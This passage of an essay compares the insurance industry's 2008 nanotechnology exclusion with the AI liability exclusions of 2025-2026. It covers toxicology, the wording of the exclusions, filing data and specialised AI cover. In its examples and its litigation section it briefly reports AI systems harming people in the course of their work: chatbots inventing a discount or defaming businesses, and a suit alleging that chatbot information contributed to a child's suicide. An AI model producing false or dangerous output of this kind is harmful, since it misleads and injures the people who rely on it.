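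Nanomaterials may still have hurt people. In 2014 Shane Journeay and Rose Goldman published a case report about a chemist who handled nickel nanoparticle powder without protection and developed throat irritation and a nickel allergy. Covington called it the first known case of harm from nanomaterials at work and found no sign of a lawsuit. But an earlier study had described seven workers who fell ill, two of whom died, at a Chinese workshop where they sprayed paint containing nanoparticles. The researchers thought the illness was related to nanomaterials, but the American College of Environmental Lawyers noted that others questioned this. Murphy and colleagues' statement that nanotechnology had gone two decades without a documented death or injury is therefore too strong.

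The closest thing to a large nanotechnology claim involved metal-on-metal hip replacements, which their maker had not designed with nanotechnology. Patients sued the maker, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. One of their theories, which Covington called controversial, was that the metal surfaces rubbed together and produced cobalt nanoparticles. In 2018, an appeals court overturned a verdict for some of the patients and ordered a new trial, for reasons unrelated to nanoparticles. An exclusion for products "involving Nanotechnology" would probably not have applied, because the particles came from wear, not engineering.

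Insurers may also have paid nanotechnology claims without recognising them. The KBS Research Bulletin raised this possibility because nanotechnology has no agreed definition and many customers never have to say what their products contain. One possible example is the battery fires that grounded Boeing's 787 fleet in 2013, which Finley linked to nanoparticles used in making the batteries. Even if he was right, an insurer would probably have recorded the loss under aviation or batteries.

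Glady's *Nanotechnology Liability Outlook 2019*, an article for the American Bar Association, described nanotechnology litigation as "still very quiet". In 2021, Murphy and colleagues knew of no claims by employees over engineered nanomaterials. PropertyCasualty360's *Nanoparticles the Next Asbestos* (2024) still discussed product liability as something that "may arise".

A shortage of interested lawyers does not explain the lack of claims. In 2009 Monica showed a website called "Carbon Nanotube Attorney", which was aimed at people who had mesothelioma but no obvious exposure to asbestos.

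### What toxicologists have found since 2008

The evidence that some nanotubes are dangerous has grown stronger. The 2008 mouse studies used injections, but in 2013 the US workplace safety research agency, NIOSH, reported that inhalation alone had caused inflammation, granulomas and lung scarring in laboratory animals. It recommended an exposure limit of 1 microgram of carbon per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours.

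In 2014 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified MWCNT-7, the type of multi-walled nanotube that Takagi's team had injected, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The agency found too little evidence to classify any other nanotubes. In 2016 a Japanese team reported that rats exposed to airborne MWCNT-7 for two years had developed lung cancer, but not mesothelioma. In a 2017 study that Glady cites, mice did develop mesothelioma after researchers put long nanotubes directly into the space around their lungs.

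Regulators are still deciding how to treat carbon nanotubes and nanofibres. In June 2020 two campaign groups asked Massachusetts to add them to its list of toxic or hazardous substances, according to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Carbon Nanotube and Fiber Policy Analysis* (2025). The state's science advisers supported the listing and recommended stricter treatment for multi-walled nanotubes. The institute's *Carbon Nanotube and Carbon Nanofiber Policy Analysis* (2026) was still a draft in January 2026, awaiting a vote by the programme's council.

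The later research supports Continental Western's worry about some nanotubes, but still not an exclusion for all nanotechnology.

### Why few claims do not settle the question

Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after a person first breathes in asbestos. A worker who began handling nanotubes in 2008 had been exposed for at most eighteen years by 2026. If nanotubes cause disease as slowly as asbestos, few cases would have appeared yet, even if many workers had inhaled dangerous amounts. The absence of claims is, however, evidence against quick, widespread injury from ordinary consumer products containing nanomaterials, which people have used in large numbers for two decades.

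Better workplace controls may also have prevented some of the harm. Asbestos workers spent decades in heavy dust, whereas NIOSH recommends fume hoods, ventilation and protective equipment for people who handle nanomaterials. But a University of California survey of 74 nanotechnology firms, summarised by Kingdollar, found that 62% did not monitor workers' exposure and fewer than half required protective equipment. If controls do keep exposure low, nanotubes could be as hazardous as insurers feared and still produce few claims.

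Sick people may also struggle to prove their case, because a claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant's product probably caused the illness. PropertyCasualty360 gives the example of a cosmetics customer who falls ill years later and cannot tell whether the cause was the shop, a product used at home or something else. If a nanotube worker developed mesothelioma, doctors would probably suspect asbestos first.

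The lack of claims has probably helped keep exclusions rare. The Limerick researchers expected insurers to exclude nanotechnology from general liability policies if an accident or illness were blamed on it. Murphy and colleagues thought small nanomaterial firms would suffer most, because they could not afford to cover their own losses and might not be able to operate legally without compulsory insurance.

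## The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026, set beside the 2008 wording

W. R. Berkley, which owns the four insurers behind the 2008 nanotechnology exclusion, was also among the first to exclude AI. Its AI exclusion drew wide attention in 2025. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard insurance forms, followed with shorter exclusions for generative AI.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Berkley wrote its form for directors and officers (D&O), professional liability and fiduciary liability policies, not for general liability policies. D&O insurance covers a company's leaders against claims such as shareholder lawsuits, professional liability insurance covers mistakes in services such as accounting, and fiduciary liability insurance covers the people who run employee benefit plans.

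National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a May 2025 article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, reprints the wording. The form excludes claims arising from any "actual or alleged" use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", even if the policyholder never used AI. If a criminal uses AI to forge a client's instructions and an accountant fails to notice the forgery, the accountant has no cover for the client's claim. As with the 2008 form, a false accusation is enough to remove cover.

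The exclusion also applies to what a company says about AI, including its plans for the technology and its assessment of threats from competitors. Suppose a textbook publisher tells investors that chatbots will not hurt its sales. If sales collapse and shareholders sue, the publisher's D&O policy would not pay, even if the publisher had never used AI. Hunton's lawyers expected Berkley to first invoke the exclusion in shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI.

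Berkley defines AI as any "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The wording is almost identical to the OECD's definition of an AI system. That definition describes a whole field of technology, so borrowing it produced a very broad exclusion. Lloyd's, by contrast, had hoped in 2007 that an agreed definition of nanotechnology would allow tighter exclusions.

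### ISO's three endorsements

ISO's forms are optional endorsements, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces all three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a CGL policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that covers products and completed work.

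Each form applies to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The forms define this as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk, ISO's parent, based the definition on existing ones from government sources and the NAIC, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by the Big "I", a trade group for insurance agents.

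The forms do not say who must have used the AI, or how much it must have contributed. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, gave the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

### A spam filter and a libellous chatbot

A spam filter is a good test of both definitions because businesses have used them for decades without alarming their insurers. The filter infers from an email's contents whether it is junk and decides where to put it, so it is AI under Berkley's definition. Suppose an accountant's filter hides a client's message about a tax deadline, and the client has to pay a fine and sues. Berkley could argue that the claim arose from the use of AI.

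Under ISO's definition, whether the filter counts as generative AI depends on how it works. An older filter may learn from data but only labels messages. An insurer could call the label a "response", a word the form doesn't define, though that would stretch the meaning of "generative". A filter built on a large language model fits more easily, because the definition requires only the ability to create content. If that filter hid a supplier's warning about a faulty gas valve and the valve then injured a customer, CG 40 47 might remove cover even though nobody had used AI to write anything.

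Suppose a roofing company's chatbot falsely tells customers that a competitor is on trial for fraud. The chatbot clearly meets both definitions. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove the roofer's cover for a libel suit, while CG 35 08 would make no difference. Berkley's form would matter if the roofer's shareholders sued its directors over the statement.

Both AI definitions therefore include the products that worry insurers, whereas Continental Western's 2008 definition arguably fitted an ordinary sunscreen better than one containing nanoparticles. But Berkley's definition also includes many harmless products, as the 2008 wording did, and ISO's leaves room for argument about any software that contains a language model.

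Hunton's lawyers predicted disputes over Berkley's definition because the brokers, claims handlers and judges who must apply it are not AI engineers. The definition is much harder for them to apply to a filter inside someone else's software than to a chatbot. Naming products in the exclusion solves this problem only temporarily. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes an exclusion from Hamilton Insurance Group that lists ChatGPT and Bard among its examples, and Google has since renamed Bard.

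### Filings, approvals and actual use

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities. According to *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, PYMNTS's summary of the story, AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would probably become more common. AIG also told the newspaper that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at that time, though approval would let it use them later.

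Many more insurers then filed exclusions. Trades Coverage searched state records up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of these were in force. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents.

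The headline of Rosanes's later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), overstates this evidence. The 2,369 records are filings, not policies, and they include umbrella and professional liability forms as well as CGL forms. One insurer filing the same form in thirty states could account for thirty of them. The number of policies with an exclusion could be much lower than 2,369 or much higher, since an insurer can attach one filed form to thousands of policies.

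Regulators have refused very few of these forms. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", reports that regulators had approved just over 41% and refused fewer than 1%, based on data for 1 January to 21 April from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. Many of the rest were probably still under review or in states where a form can take effect without a formal decision. *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, from PYMNTS, cites a report by The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. That figure covers only three insurers, so the two rates do not necessarily conflict.

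According to Insuraviews, regulators who rejected a form objected to overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions, language removing the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws. Critics made the first two complaints about Continental Western's form in 2008.

It is much less clear how often insurers use the exclusions. Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may apply only to risky customers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some direct evidence comes from the broker Gallagher, which told construction companies in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 was "beginning to appear" on CGL policies.

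Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk evidence to underwriters, made the stronger claim in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most companies had lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. She gave no count of affected policies, and she warned that filing an exclusion does not mean an insurer has implemented it.

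By July 2026 there was still no leading case on how to interpret AI exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM. She told Insurance Journal that she expected the first disputes to involve directors and officers (D&O) and professional liability policies.

### Specialised cover for AI

Some insurers were selling affirmative cover for AI before ISO published its exclusions. By May 2025 Munich Re had introduced AI-specific products, and the start-up Armilla had launched a policy with Lloyd's. PYMNTS lists both, along with Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, as sellers of standalone AI liability policies. Their limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and their annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

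Testudo, another start-up, published more detail about the policy it planned to sell through Lloyd's from the end of 2025. The policy would be claims-made and cover the following kinds of loss when AI output caused them:

- financial loss to others from errors;
- defamation and infringement of intellectual property;
- bodily injury and property damage;
- unauthorised disclosure of data.

Testudo did not plan to insure AI developers, or firms that customise a general-purpose model to build their own product. A retailer using a bought-in chatbot could apply, but the company that built the chatbot could not. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would use ISO's exclusions immediately, though every exclusion would create a possible customer for his company.

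Other insurers add small amounts of AI cover to existing policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes an endorsement from QBE that covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy limit, or €250,000 on a €10 million policy.

Kenneally thought the specialised policies were usually narrow and their limits could be low for the risk. Rosanes reported that no admitted insurer sold a replacement for the general liability cover that ISO's forms remove. A small contractor would have to look for one among surplus lines insurers.

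### The case against blanket exclusions

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website that gives its authors' own views, argues that insurers should require good risk management instead of excluding AI. Cyber insurers already ask customers about their security and charge less when it is strong. An AI insurer could similarly ask for testing, documentation and plans for handling incidents.

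The idea is sensible, but insurers could not reuse their cyber questionnaires unchanged. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. She judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). A password system can confirm who is using a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot's answer is true. Her company would benefit if insurers adopted new controls, but the password example supports her argument.

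Lawyers for policyholders doubt that broad exclusions will work as insurers intend. Policyholder Pulse notes that an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. An insurer might therefore still have to pay the legal costs of a company accused of both a bad AI forecast and ordinary mismanagement. Courts may also reject a reading of an exclusion that leaves the policy covering almost nothing, and the argument against such a reading will become stronger as businesses use AI in more of their work.

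The exclusions may even help policyholders claim under older policies. Policyholders could argue that if an insurer needed a new exclusion in 2026, its 2023 policy presumably covered AI. ISO's forms are vulnerable to this argument. PropertyCasualty360 says the forms clarify that standard policies were never meant to include generative AI, but also that attaching them will generally reduce cover, which implies that the standard policies provided some.

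The best argument for exclusions is that one fault could cause many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's AI agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses caused by an error at an AI provider. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports his upper figure as 10,000 losses.

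Suppose a faulty update to a popular chatbot leaves 10,000 businesses owing $500,000 each. Their insurers would face $5 billion in claims. A $2 million aggregate limit on each policy would not reduce that total, because no business would reach its limit. Even if each business managed its risks carefully, that might not help much, since all would depend on the same provider.

But this argument does not justify excluding every AI loss. Levin's contractor with one bad estimate has a claim unrelated to anyone else's. Chubb's approach fits the problem better because it has agreed to cover some AI incidents while excluding events that could cause widespread losses. Insuraviews expects more insurers to move in a similar direction by writing exclusions that restore cover for customers who disclose their AI use and can show how it works.

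John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, also opposed a broad exclusion, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI merely changes an existing risk, it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has a commercial reason to want broad cover, but Studer's point applies directly to ISO's "arising out of" wording.

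### Nanotechnology and AI compared

Insurance writers often compare AI with cyber risk. Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describe how insurers discovered that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses, then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Nanotechnology is a useful second comparison because its exclusions did not spread as cyber exclusions did.

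Continental Western feared disease that might appear decades after a worker inhaled nanotubes. An AI system, by contrast, can libel a company or give a customer bad advice in seconds, and the victim will often know within weeks. Insurers should therefore learn much sooner whether AI claims are expensive, if enough of them keep covering AI to collect the data. Some AI harms will take longer to appear. For example, a beam that an engineer relied on AI to design might not fail for twenty years.

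The AI exclusions also followed lawsuits, whereas there were no known nanotechnology claims in 2008. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company, was seeking at least $110 million from Google, whose AI search summary had allegedly said that a state attorney general was suing Wolf River. In another case, Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

A study by Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. General liability insurers are exposed to only some of these lawsuits, because 11.9% were patent cases and 11.2% were copyright cases, and the standard CGL policy already excludes patent claims and most copyright claims. The Air Canada dispute involved neither physical injury nor libel, so ISO's forms would not have changed whether it was covered, although Berkley's form expressly mentions promises made by chatbots. In October 2026 Doyle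 still described "very limited claim activity to date".

Some AI lawsuits are the kind a general liability policy covers. Big "I" cites a suit by parents who allege that information from a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide. There was therefore more evidence for the AI exclusions than for the 2008 form, but the rise in lawsuits overstates the difference because some of the suits fall under other kinds of insurance.

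Losses from nanotubes could be correlated too. If researchers proved that a common type caused cancer, workers at many companies might file claims. But those claims would probably build up over years, as asbestos claims did, giving insurers time to raise prices and set money aside. A fault in a widely used AI model, by contrast, could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

Lyons gives a smaller, realistic example, in which a badly adjusted AI vision system approves a whole production run of defective goods. ISO's exclusion might not apply if the system only sorts parts into good and bad because, as with the older spam filter, it is unclear whether a label is a "response".

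The number of insurers involved is perhaps the clearest difference. In 2008 one group wrote an exclusion, and there is little evidence that others copied it. In early 2026 seven insurers accounted for over 60% of generative AI exclusion filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone accounted for almost 28%. Insuraviews saw this as a sign of ISO's influence, since most of the wording followed ISO's.

ISO responded to nanotechnology in 2011 by creating business classifications to collect loss data, but it wrote no exclusion. It did write exclusions for AI, after insurers asked for them. An insurer that wants to exclude AI can now adopt a standard form, whereas Continental Western had to write its own nanotechnology exclusion and defend it alone.

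Lam defended ISO's exclusions by arguing that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all. Continental Western made a similar argument for its own exclusion in 2008. Both arguments depend on how much cover the exclusions leave. A factory that uses AI only to write advertisements would keep most of its protection under CG 40 47, but a firm that uses AI in every job might not.

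Competition could still limit how often insurers use the forms, as it probably did with nanotechnology. McMullin thought that broad AI exclusions might make policies less attractive to buyers, and that some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead.
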